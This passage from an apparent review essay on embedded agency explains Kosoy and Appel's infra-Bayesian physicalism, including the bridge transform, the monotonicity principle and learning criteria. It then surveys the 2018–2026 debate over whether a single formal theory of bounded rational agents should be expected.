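Everything so far applies to agents with fixed channels. Kosoy argues for going further with the example of a robot whose camera is covered by a towel, so that every pixel goes black. A robot that reasons like AIXI must take seriously the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black, because that event is very easy to describe in terms of its percepts. A physicist would dismiss this hypothesis, because one camera going dark is a complicated event in terms of particles and fields and has no special importance. The robot also can't use a theory such as evolution to explain its own existence, because all its hypotheses are about what it will perceive.

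Kosoy and Appel therefore describe the world from a bird's-eye view, without the bridge hypotheses of earlier attempts. Their hypotheses are about two things at once:

- *Computational facts.* Take a finite set of programs. An answer sheet $\gamma$ lists one output for each program, and $\Gamma$ is the set of all possible answer sheets. Only one sheet is correct, but the agent is too small to know which. (If a program never halts, its entry is meaningless but harmless, since nothing will ever contradict it.)
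- *Physical states.* $\Phi$ is a finite set of possible histories of the universe. Each hypothesis can have its own $\Phi$, so one may describe atoms and another tennis balls.

A hypothesis $\Theta$ is a set of contributions over pairs $(\gamma, \varphi)$, where $\gamma$ is an answer sheet and $\varphi$ is a physical history. A contribution is like a probability distribution except that its weights may add up to less than 1. The set must be closed and convex, and if it contains a contribution, it must also contain every smaller one. The agent now minimizes its worst expected loss instead of maximizing utility. Missing weight adds no loss, so it serves the same purpose as infinite utility did in Newcomb's problem.

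The bridge transform determines which programs such a universe runs. It adds a third item to each pair, a set $\alpha$ of answer sheets that the physical history leaves open. A contribution $\omega$ on triples $(\gamma, \alpha, \varphi)$ belongs to the transform $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ if it meets two conditions:

1. $\omega$ gives weight only to triples with $\gamma \in \alpha$.
2. For every function $s$ from answer sheets to answer sheets, the contribution
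$$\theta_s(\gamma', \varphi) = \sum_{\alpha \ni \gamma'} \;\; \sum_{\gamma:\, s(\gamma) = \gamma'} \omega(\gamma, \alpha, \varphi)$$
belongs to $\Theta$.

The function $s$ replaces the answers with different ones, and the sum over $\alpha$ drops any replacement that the physical history would have revealed. The second condition therefore means that if a change to the answers leaves no physical trace, the agent must already have considered the result possible. If all the sheets in $\alpha$ agree on a program's output, the universe runs that program.

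Suppose a universe consists of a lamp, and two programs, P and Q, each output 0 or 1. The lamp is on if P outputs 1 and off if P outputs 0, and the hypothesis includes every contribution that obeys this rule. The label 01 denotes the answer sheet on which P outputs 0 and Q outputs 1.

- Suppose the lamp is off. Then $\alpha$ can't contain 10 or 11, because swapping the true sheet for one of these would put an unlit lamp together with P outputting 1, which the hypothesis excludes. All the sheets in $\alpha$ therefore agree that P outputs 0, and the same reasoning applies when the lamp is on. The universe runs P.
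- $\alpha$ can be {00, 01}, which leaves Q's output open, so the universe need not run Q.
- $\alpha$ can also be just {00} or just {01}, so the universe might run Q after all.

The transform can establish that the universe runs a program, but never that it does not.

A program can also run with some probability. Suppose the lamp is faulty and shows P's output correctly only 90% of the time. This is the same as showing the right output 80% of the time and otherwise lighting up at random. Kosoy and Appel prove that the universe then runs P with probability at least 80%. In general, each output of P gives a distribution over physical histories, and the bound is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which measures how little they overlap.

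### Why ordinary probability will not do

Kosoy argues that with ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, the universe would count as running more or less every program. For example, in a universe whose lamp is always off, nothing depends on the program P, so it should be possible that P does not run. Suppose the agent has an ordinary belief that gives each output of P a probability of one half.

1. The belief puts weight 1/2 on "P outputs 0, lamp off" and 1/2 on "P outputs 1, lamp off".
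2. Suppose some contribution in the transform has total weight 1, and part of that weight, $m$, is on cases in which P outputs 1 but the lamp leaves P's output open.
3. Let $s$ change every output to 0. The weight $m$ moves to "P outputs 0, lamp off", which now has weight $1/2 + m$.
4. The belief allows only 1/2 there, so $m$ must be zero. The same argument works with the outputs reversed.

So P counts as running whenever the weights add up to 1, but it may not when they add up to less. If the agent instead has Knightian uncertainty about P, "P outputs 0, lamp off" can have any weight up to 1, and the contradiction disappears.

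The agent needs the same Knightian uncertainty about itself. To evaluate what would happen if a program output 0, it keeps only the contributions in which the program outputs 0, and it does not divide by the probability of that output, which might be zero. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that was certain of taking the $5 would be left with only the zero-weight contribution when it considered the $10. That contribution has no loss, so the agent would rate the $10 as perfect. An agent with Knightian uncertainty about its own choice avoids this. But Demski and Garrabrant's example requires deriving the payoff of the $10 from the agent's code, and the theory does not do this. The payoff has to come from the hypothesis, and so from the prior and from learning.

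### Finding oneself, and caring about computations

A physicalist agent knows its own source code $G$, which any program can obtain by a standard trick called quining. $G$ takes a history of actions and observations and returns an action. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent considers what $G$ might do on seeing one, such as raising its left hand or its right. If the physical world would differ between these cases, the universe runs $G$ with a red room as input, and the agent should expect to see one. If the universe never runs $G$, the agent can ignore that universe. The agent can now represent being destroyed by a falling anvil, as a universe that doesn't run $G$ on any history after the impact.

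The number of copies of an agent makes no difference, and Kosoy's reason is that nobody can say how many there are. Two servers running the agent in different rooms may seem to be two copies, but it is unclear whether one computer that calculates every byte twice, to guard against cosmic rays, also counts as two.

When the agent compares policies, each policy constrains $G$ only on histories whose every earlier stage the universe also ran, and in which the agent's computer has given correct results. Without this restriction, the agent would be responsible for what it does if someone runs $G$ with false memories, and it could never trust its memory enough to learn. Kosoy and Appel consider this definition tentative.

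The loss $L(\gamma, \alpha)$ depends only on what programs output and which ones the universe runs. A selfish agent can want the universe to run $G$ on pleasant inputs. For Soares's diamond-making agent, someone has to supply a program that simulates a physics in which diamond is defined. The agent then wants the universe to run the histories that contain a lot of diamond. This requires no bridge to the atoms of the real world, but the agent will be just as satisfied with simulated diamond. As Filan pointed out, the agent also can't distinguish a quantum universe with a simulation of classical physics from a classical universe with a simulation of quantum physics. Kosoy accepts this as a consequence of the view that only computations matter. People who want real diamonds may reasonably feel that the theory replaces their goal with a different one.

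The loss of a policy $\pi$ is the worst expected loss over the contributions consistent with it:

$$L_{\text{pol}}(\pi) = \max\big\{\, \mathbb{E}_\theta[L] \;:\; \theta \in \mathrm{Br}(\text{prior}),\ \theta \text{ consistent with } \pi \,\big\}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Br}(\text{prior})$ is the average of the transforms of all the hypotheses, weighted by the prior, after dropping the physical states. The agent's intelligence is then

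$$g(G) = -\log \Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\big[\, L_{\text{pol}}(\pi) \le L_{\text{pol}}(G^*) \,\big],$$

where $G^*$ is the policy that $G$ actually follows and $\xi$ is some way of drawing policies at random. With logarithms to base 2, an agent scores 10 if one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well. The Legg–Hutter measure adds up rewards, whereas this one measures how hard it would be to do as well by luck.

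### How much the statement covers

Infra-Bayesian physicalism nearly passes the first three of the four tests. Its objects are exact as long as all sets are finite, although Kosoy and Appel left the choice of prior open. Kosoy told Filan that a version of Solomonoff's prior, with an oracle as the source of Knightian uncertainty, should not be hard to construct. Given a prior and a loss, $L_{\text{pol}}$ and $g$ define success. With finitely many policies, some policy has the lowest loss. It is less clear that an agent exists whose own code carries out that policy, because changing the code also changes what the agent looks for in the universe. There is no obvious physicalist AIXI, since no agent can have infinite $g$. Kosoy and Appel expect that an infinite version of the theory would contain agents with any finite score, but have not proved this.

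The theory also covers the old problem as a special case. Kosoy and Appel proved that if a boundary separates the agent from its environment, and nothing else in the world simulates the agent, their loss for each policy equals the ordinary loss.

Real physics is a harder case, because a quantum universe has no single distribution over physical histories. Kosoy proposed assigning every measurable quantity its usual quantum probabilities, with Knightian uncertainty about how the quantities are correlated. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* develops this idea with examples and theorems, but calls the framework "still somewhat tentative".

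Of the four features of embeddedness, the theory best covers the missing boundary and the agent's small size. $G$ still has a fixed list of possible inputs and outputs, but they are the arguments and results of a program and need not correspond to any particular part of the physical world. The theory covers little of self-improvement and nothing of the problem of parts that work against the whole.

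The problems that infra-Bayesian physicalism does cover are good evidence for a common cause. Kosoy and Appel needed to know what a loss can depend on and what it means to follow a different policy, and found that they could answer both questions with the bridge transform. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a post by Ogren, makes a similar argument. The theory was mainly motivated by the towel problem, and an arbitrary solution to that problem would be unlikely to also help with counterfactuals, unobserved goals and self-location. The argument has some force, but these problems are closely related, since each depends on which computations the universe runs. A successful treatment of successors or of conflicting subsystems would be stronger evidence, because those problems look less alike.

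### The monotonicity principle

Nothing in the lamp universe could ever rule out that Q was running. Kosoy and Appel accept this because a more detailed description of the world might always reveal further computations, just as a description of atoms may reveal things that a description of tennis balls leaves out. But an agent that plans for the worst case then can't usefully want a program not to run, because in the worst case the program runs whatever the agent does. This is the monotonicity principle, under which running more programs can never make things worse for the agent.

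Suppose that an agent cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room. A universe in which it sees neither must be at least as bad for it as one in which it sees either, and a universe in which it sees both must be at least as good. More generally, a selfish physicalist must consider death the worst outcome and can never object to extra copies of itself, even miserable ones. An unselfish one must consider the destruction of everything it cares about worse than any amount of suffering, whereas most people can easily imagine a world so bad that it would be better if it didn't exist.

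Kosoy and Appel offered four responses, which they listed roughly from most to least plausible:

- Humans are not perfect physicalists, so a theory of perfect physicalists need not fit them.
- The formalism is wrong somewhere.
- No agent can be certain what follows its death, so a preference for death may really be a belief in some kind of afterlife.
- The principle is correct, and people should accept its consequences.

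They also argued that an AI with a monotonic version of its user's goals would nearly always do what the user wanted. It would go wrong mainly when it had to choose between the end of everything and something even worse, and they reasoned that it would face that choice only if something else had already gone badly wrong. The argument is reassuring about typical outcomes, but much less so about the extreme ones, which matter most in a theory of worst cases.

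In a review a year after publication, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. She wrote that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange. She had found no new problems, had made little progress on the open ones, and still considered the theory her best guess about how an agent should reason from inside the world.

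Ogren's April 2025 post removes the principle, using mathematics that Ogren credits entirely to Kosoy. It defines a valid hypothesis directly as a set of contributions on pairs $(\gamma, \alpha)$ that meets two conditions. The true answer sheet must be one that the physical world leaves open, and the agent can't be sure of a program's output unless something runs the program. For instance, the agent can't be certain that 7 × 9 = 63 in a universe where nothing depends on the answer.

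To get such hypotheses from physics, Ogren uses a conservative bridge transform. Roughly, it keeps only the contributions in which $\alpha$ is as large as possible, so that a program runs only if the hypothesis requires it to. With the lamp off, $\alpha$ must be {00, 01}, and the agent can be confident that Q is not running. The agent can now have any loss function, including one that counts some computations as bad. In the original theory, a selfish agent with several copies had to judge its situation by the best-off copy alone, but it no longer has to.

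The drawback is that learning more can now add possibilities. Ogren's counterexample has one program with two possible outputs and a universe with only one physical state. An agent with no idea how the program and the universe are related concludes confidently that the program is not running. If it then narrows its belief to "the program outputs 1", it must conclude that the program is running, which it had ruled out. Under the original transform, the ignorant agent would have thought that the program might or might not be running.

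In 2021 Kosoy and Appel considered a similar way around the old principle but set it aside because they expected it to interfere with learning. Kosoy still thinks the principle reflects a fact about learning, which is that an agent can discover that a program is running but can never confidently discover that it isn't. The new version allows goals that the old principle ruled out, but it therefore can't guarantee that the agent will learn whether it has achieved them.

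### What an agent could learn

The original theory contains no theorem about learning. Ogren calls this its biggest remaining hole. Kosoy, who has since renamed the theory "formal computational realism", has sketched a definition of what such an agent should learn. She starts from the observation that learning about the physical world is impossible in general, since one wrong experiment may do permanent damage. Learning about mathematics is safer, because a program that gives a disappointing answer does no harm. Her agent therefore has three modules:

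- The Simulator is a computer that runs any program on request.
- The Learner experiments with the Simulator for a time $\tau$ and then writes a program.
- The Controller runs that program in the outside world.

Let $\ell_\tau(\pi)$ be the expected loss if the Learner follows policy $\pi$ when it has time $\tau$, and let $\mu$ be the way it actually behaves. Apart from a correction for randomized choices, the condition is

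$$\sum_{\tau < N} \ell_\tau(\mu) \;\le\; \sum_{\tau < N} \Big[ \min_\pi \ell_\tau(\pi) + q_\tau\, \epsilon(\Theta, N) \Big].$$

Here $\Theta$ is the true hypothesis about mathematics, $q_\tau$ is the probability that the universe contains the agent, and $\epsilon$ must shrink to zero as $N$ grows. With enough computing time, the Learner should on average do nearly as well as if it had known $\Theta$ from the start.

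This is a standard of success, which Cartesian frames lacked, but Kosoy gives no algorithm that meets it. It also brings back part of the boundary that physicalism removed. The agent must trust its memory, its Simulator and its Controller. The definition also deliberately ignores the side effects of the Learner's experiments, so it would not count the heat in Soares's game Heating Up against the Learner. Kosoy argues that the Learner is unlikely to become dangerous while it has no access to outside observations, which is reasonable but does not address the heat.

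Most of the proved results are about infra-Bayesian agents with ordinary channels. The usual goal is to bound regret, which is how much an agent loses compared with one that knew the right hypothesis in advance. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses that give a recommended action for each situation and guarantee only that the reward, plus some value $f$ assigned to the next state, will average at least $c$. Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), which was on the programme of the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, is in the same line of work.

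*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. The learner stores only the corners of its convex sets, which are enough to find the worst case. In a test with Knightian uncertainty, it had lower worst-case regret than standard learners, and it took one box in Newcomb's problem. But it handles only problems without states, where the agent's choices don't change the situation it faces next, so it is far from handling an agent that can alter its surroundings or itself.

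How much computation a physicalist agent would need is also unclear. Kosoy told Filan that this depends on the prior, as it does for ordinary agents. A prior over small, simple worlds may be manageable, while one like Solomonoff's is not. The bridge transform adds another difficulty. Ten programs with two possible outputs each have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ answer sheets, so there are $2^{1024}$ possible sets $\alpha$. A clever method may not have to list them all, but Kosoy and Appel left the transform's complexity open. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), from October, addresses tractability in a much simpler setting, where an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs.

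### Trusting a successor

Kosoy told Filan that research on self-improvement could begin without physicalism. An infra-Bayesian agent with a computer to experiment on can already reason about programs smarter than itself, since its hypotheses don't have to predict everything those programs do. To trust a successor, an agent needs beliefs like a guarantee that some action will bring at least $c$ on average. It could then expect a stronger successor to achieve a good result without foreseeing its actions.

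Nobody has shown how the agent would come to hold such a belief for good reasons. The Löbian obstacle arose because an agent could not establish that its successor's proofs were reliable, and an infra-Bayesian agent needs some other evidence that the guarantee holds. If it has none and leaves the successor's behaviour completely open, it must plan for the worst possible successor and will not build one. A selfish physicalist agent has a further problem because its loss depends on whether the universe runs the agent's source code, so an improved version with different code would not count as itself.

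## 2018 to 2026: whether a single theory of agency should be expected

Infra-Bayesian physicalism leaves out most questions about an agent's successors and conflicts between its parts, and researchers disagree about whether to expect a single theory that covers all of embedded agency. The disagreement is older than infra-Bayesian physicalism and is about whether there is a compact theory of bounded agents, meaning agents with limited computing power. No theorem settles this, so most of the arguments are analogies with other sciences.

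### Momentum or fitness

In September 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, named one side of the dispute "realism about rationality". According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate, he meant the view that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is essential to biology too, but biologists can't write a short equation for an organism's fitness in terms of its traits, because fitness depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings.

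Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness, partly because the known examples (people, animals and neural networks) are all messy. He did not count AIXI as a simple theory of intelligence, for the same reason he did not count physics as a simple theory of biology.

Kosoy disagreed, pointing out that fitness has a simple definition, the expected number of descendants, and that biologists routinely study evolution with mathematics. No simple formula gives the fitness of a particular organism, but none gives the coastline of Africa either, and there could still be a fairly simple theory of which continents are possible. She likewise expected individual minds to be complicated but the general theory of intelligence to be simple. She considered rationality more fundamental than physics because it covers how to arrive at a theory of physics.

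That reason is the weak point. Ngo answered that mathematics lets people analyse noughts and crosses but is much more complicated than the game. Similarly, people may need rationality to find simple theories even if rationality isn't simple itself. This objection doesn't affect Kosoy's distinction between individual minds and the general theory, which doesn't depend on that reason.

In another exchange, which bears more directly on formal problem statements, one reader pointed out that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. The schoolbook method for multiplying two $n \times n$ tables of numbers takes about $n^3$ steps. A more complicated method takes about $n^{2.8}$, and far more complicated ones take about $n^{2.4}$. When $n$ is 1,000, these come to about a billion, 250 million and 16 million steps, ignoring constant factors. The best methods of thinking might be complicated in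 the same way.

The reply was that either some method people can understand achieves the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication, or the methods become more and more complicated as the exponent improves. Mathematicians could hope to prove which is true, and the problem is equally exact either way. So even if embedded agency had only messy solutions, it could still have a single formal statement, though that statement would be less useful.

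### Whether the theory would help

Demski thought that rationality was closer to biological fitness than to momentum, and that this made little difference to his work. Biologists before Darwin had good reason to look for a theory of evolution, because the similarities between animals needed explaining. Demski thought the similarities between agents needed explaining too.

Shah thought the difference mattered. A programmer can write a search engine without thinking about logic gates, because the gates do almost exactly what the theory of them predicts. A less precise theory supports only conclusions close to the theory itself. For example, evolution implies that overusing antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. *Something like realism about rationality* reconstructs Shah's argument from three premises:

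1. It is very hard to use an imprecise theory to build things two or more levels above it.
2. Real AI systems are at least two levels above any mathematical theory of embedded rationality.
3. Such theories will always be imprecise.

One reader questioned the first premise, since computers keep working when a few transistors fail. Computers can do this because engineers know roughly how often transistors fail and design the higher levels to tolerate those failures. A theory of agency would need equally good estimates of its own errors. The third premise is close to what Ngo was arguing, so it can't support his argument.

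*Something like realism about rationality* points out that Ngo doubted that a mathematical theory of embedded rationality exists, while Shah doubted that having one would help make AI safe. Only Ngo's doubt is relevant to whether embedded agency is a single problem.

Ngo later said that the disagreement was mainly about how much we can learn about real systems from the limiting case of very high intelligence. He argued that "perfect fitness" makes no sense even to someone who knows the theory of evolution, and suspected the same of perfect rationality. Demski partly agreed, but he thought logical induction had already moved away from that limit, because it describes how a limited reasoner improves. He said that most work in the field starts with an ideal and tries to make it realistic.

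Since then, Ngo has endorsed something very close to the view he once criticised. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he writes that the principles of agency are "scale-free", so that evidence from economics and politics can inform technical work on AI. If he is right, one theory might describe the parts of a mind, a whole person and a company, which would bring subsystem alignment and robust delegation closer together. But he presents this as his own inside view, without a theorem or an experiment to support it.

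### Agency compared with life

In February 2026, Wyeth, a doctoral student advised by Hutter, reopened the question in an essay, *We are confused about agency*. The title is a common slogan among researchers influenced by MIRI, who use it to argue that AI development should wait for more mathematics. Wyeth reads "we" as everyone, and points out that knowing everyone is confused requires serious scholarship.

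"Confused" is also stronger than "ignorant", because it suggests that nobody has the right concepts even to begin. Wyeth thinks this is an overstatement. Statistics, economics, game theory, learning theory and several other fields study agency, and they share powerful concepts such as probability. He admits that he has not mastered all these fields, but thinks that together they very likely supply most of the concepts needed.

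Much of the history of embedded agency supports this claim. Reflective oracles rest on a fixed-point theorem from 1952 and lead to Nash equilibria. Cartesian frames turned out to be Chu spaces, and the infra-Bayesian update rule is equivalent to one that two economists had already described. The clearest exception is the bridge transform, which determines which programs a universe runs, a question that researchers in the older fields had little reason to ask.

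Wyeth's stronger claim, held with about 65% confidence, is that "confusion" is the wrong kind of description. He compares agency to life. Living things share principles such as evolution, features such as DNA, and limits set by thermodynamics, but they use many different mechanisms, some harder to understand than others. If agency is similar, researchers should expect shared principles and hard limits, but no single discovery that explains every agent.

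The comparison between agency and life is helpful but imperfect, because living things share DNA through common ancestors, while a robot and a company have no common ancestor. Any features that all agents share must come mostly from the problems they face. A good statement of those problems might therefore explain more about agency than an equally good statement of the problems living things face would explain about life.

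He advises naming specific confusions. One example is what it would mean for a powerful learning system to have a store of knowledge that people can read. Another is corrigibility, or what it means for one system to reliably allow another to correct it. He sees both as questions about trust, the first about people's trust in an AI and the second about the AI's trust in people. He is also confused about exactly how the two are connected.

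Wyeth thinks that nearly all the established research programmes already work on some particular confusion. The exceptions are Kosoy and Appel, who seem to him to be attacking the whole confusion directly. He thinks they should carry on because they are very good at it, and that the right number of people taking this path "is not zero". This judgment about how to divide up the work is compatible with either expecting a single theory of agency or not expecting one.

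### Do the flaws point to a better theory?

One reader of *We are confused about agency* replied that the field has a paradigm, expected utility maximization, and that the slogan means this paradigm has anomalies, which are clues to a much better one. Before Einstein, someone could have defended the usual concepts of space and time by pointing to all the accurate equations that used them.

Wyeth answered that expected utility theory works well for ideal agents, but he saw no reason to expect an equally elegant theory for bounded ones. Einstein replaced one elegant theory with another, which Wyeth considered unusual outside physics. Einstein also began with a specific problem, that observers in relative motion measure the same speed for light. The reader conceded that the objection assumed a clean theory of bounded agents, and accepted this as the crux.

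Einstein's example supports both Wyeth and the reader. Einstein worked on a narrow conflict, as Wyeth recommends, and resolving it changed the basic concepts of physics, which is the kind of change the reader hopes to see again. A more useful question is whether the flaws in expected utility theory have a common source.

Some agents clearly have preferences that don't fit expected utility theory. The usual defence of the theory, that a clever trader could exploit such agents, assumes that an agent can rank any two options. Suppose a woman prefers a good job as a writer to a bad one, but can't rank either against a job as a lawyer. If she accepts every swap she has no objection to, she may go from the good writing job to the law job and then to the bad writing job. She can avoid this kind of exploitation, despite the gaps in her preferences, by accepting only swaps for something she strictly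 prefers.

That flaw concerns values, and unlimited computing power would not remove it. The five-and-ten problem comes from an agent's knowledge of itself, and the Löbian obstacle from reasoning about a stronger mind. Flaws with different sources could easily need different repairs. The best evidence for a single theory is infra-Bayesianism. It gives up the single probability distribution that expected utility theory requires, and this one change helps with incomplete hypotheses, Newcomb's problem and an agent's uncertainty about its own choice.

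### The limit argument

Another reader argued that flaws in one theory usually do mean that a better one is waiting, and that the better theory contains the old one as a special case. Relativity, for example, gives Newton's results at low speeds. Let $T_b$ be a theory of agents whose computing power is limited to $b$. It should turn into the theory of unbounded agents as the limit is lifted:

$$\lim_{b \to \infty} T_b = T_\infty.$$

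Wyeth replied that this shows what a clean theory of bounded agents would have to look like, but not that one exists. The reader answered that the argument was meant only to illustrate that such correspondences also occur outside physics, not to prove that such a theory exists. The two simply had different expectations.

Wyeth is right that a simple limit is compatible with complicated finite cases. One example from geometry is the problem of packing $n$ equal circles into a square so that they are as large as possible. As $n$ grows, the best arrangements come to cover about 90.7% of the square, the same fraction as a honeycomb pattern. For ten circles, however, the best arrangement is irregular, and nobody could have worked it out from the honeycomb. The packing problem is still a single, exact problem for every $n$. A theory of bounded agents could likewise set one clear standard of success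 without giving a general recipe for meeting it.

The limit can still be used to rule out theories. Logical induction passes a test of this kind, since its prices approach a consistent set of probabilities. Physicalism passes a related test, because its loss equals the ordinary loss when a clear boundary separates the agent from the world. But the test assumes that researchers know which unbounded theory to aim for. AIXI is the obvious candidate for a single agent. Reflective AIXI is a better candidate for several equally powerful agents, though its behavior depends on the choice of oracle.

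### Biology before Darwin

Another reply argued that the comparison with life counts against Wyeth's view, because people who lack a fundamental concept may be unable to tell that it is missing. Biology before Darwin also had an extensive literature and many shared concepts, but it lacked the most important ones. A biologist might have felt that the confusion was over after Linnaeus classified the species, yet even in 1900 biologists knew nothing of the networks by which genes regulate one another.

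Wyeth answered that biology before Darwin lacked even partial answers to central questions, such as where species come from. He added that this period was short, because Lamarck, whose account of adaptation was false but roughly on the right track, was a contemporary of Darwin. This understates the gap, since Lamarck published his theory in 1809, the year Darwin was born, and *On the Origin of Species* appeared fifty years later. Wyeth acknowledged that, by the standard he now applies to agency, he might have mistaken Lamarck's theory for a well-developed one. He suspected that the theory of agency today is more formal and unified than biology was in 1800, but was unsure of the history.

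The argument from Darwin shows that having many concepts does not prove that a field has the right ones. It can't show that a particular concept is missing, since the same argument applies to any science at any time. Wyeth's own test, whether the central questions have partial answers, is more informative, and embedded agency's result is mixed. Logical induction partly explains how a small reasoner can have sensible beliefs, and the bridge transform partly explains what it means for an agent to be somewhere in the world. There is no comparable answer to the question of how to keep an agent's parts from working against it.

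The two sides disagreed less than it first seemed. Wyeth thought one person could assemble a picture that explains agency about as well as evolution and genetics explain biology, or perhaps a little worse. The reader called this a low bar, and both agreed that meeting it would not be enough to make AI safe.

They still disagreed about whether a narrow question can be studied separately. Wyeth thought it was a mistake to take on the central question of "what a mind is" in order to learn what trust is. The reader replied that a mind able to change itself may discard whatever feature the researcher has studied, so the researcher first has to know which features last. This is a serious objection to studying corrigibility alone, since a successor might drop it. The objection is weaker for beliefs, since Garrabrant and colleagues made progress on logical uncertainty with a reasoner that never modifies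 itself.

Wyeth also wondered where a core theory of agency would stop. Agents invent theories, so the subject keeps expanding to include whatever they invent. The reader suggested that the core consists of what minds converge on, what determines their eventual effects and what survives self-modification. These criteria are reasonable, but none is yet a mathematical definition.

### Actions, policies and agents

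Some of the disagreement may arise because people use one name for different questions. In *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, an earlier essay, Wyeth distinguishes three kinds of theory:

- An *action theory* is about choosing the best action.
- A *policy theory* is about the best way of making decisions when the environment may read the agent's policy directly.
- An *agent theory* is about the best agent to build physically, so it also has to take limited computing power into account.

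The answers can differ, as in the card game that Alice plays with Bob. After drawing a Low card, Alice should show it according to an action theory. Under a policy theory, she should never show her card, which costs her 25 cents on average instead of 50.

Now suppose Alice is a program, and working out the better rule uses 30 cents of electricity. She then loses 55 cents on average, more than a crude program that shows every Low card without calculating anything. An engineer who knew the game in advance would do better still by building a program that always hides its card, also without calculation. An agent theory has to compare all these designs, and the result depends on what the engineer knows.

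The distinction also applies to the earlier attempts. Everitt and colleagues compared rules for choosing actions and policies, updatelessness is about policies, and Soares's game Heating Up is about physical agents. A result about one of these may not apply to the others. The three problems may still be related, because a complete agent theory would cover policies and actions as well. Orseau and Ring's 2012 equation is an agent theory in this sense, but it gives little help with the narrower questions.

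In *Meta-theory of rationality*, the series that contains this essay, Wyeth also asks separately when a theory is useful for building agents, for describing them and for becoming a better one, and how far the answers should be connected. Hallgren (2026) addresses description in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*. He argues that calling something an agent compresses information about it, and that people do this because it helps them predict what it will do. On this view, economics, biology and robotics can use different models of agents without any of them being wrong.

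One participant in the discussion of *We are confused about agency* similarly treated agents as a loose cluster of things that learn and plan, and tried sorting a long list of examples. The participant counted nematode worms, ant swarms and Amazon as agents, but not evolution, and found the label only sometimes useful for the United Kingdom. If agents are such a cluster, a formal statement of embedded agency will have to stipulate which systems it covers, because there is no natural boundary between agents and other things. This is not a problem in itself, since Solomonoff's problem also begins by choosing a class of machines. But a theory of when it is useful to call something an agent could succeed completely without establishing what Emmy should do.
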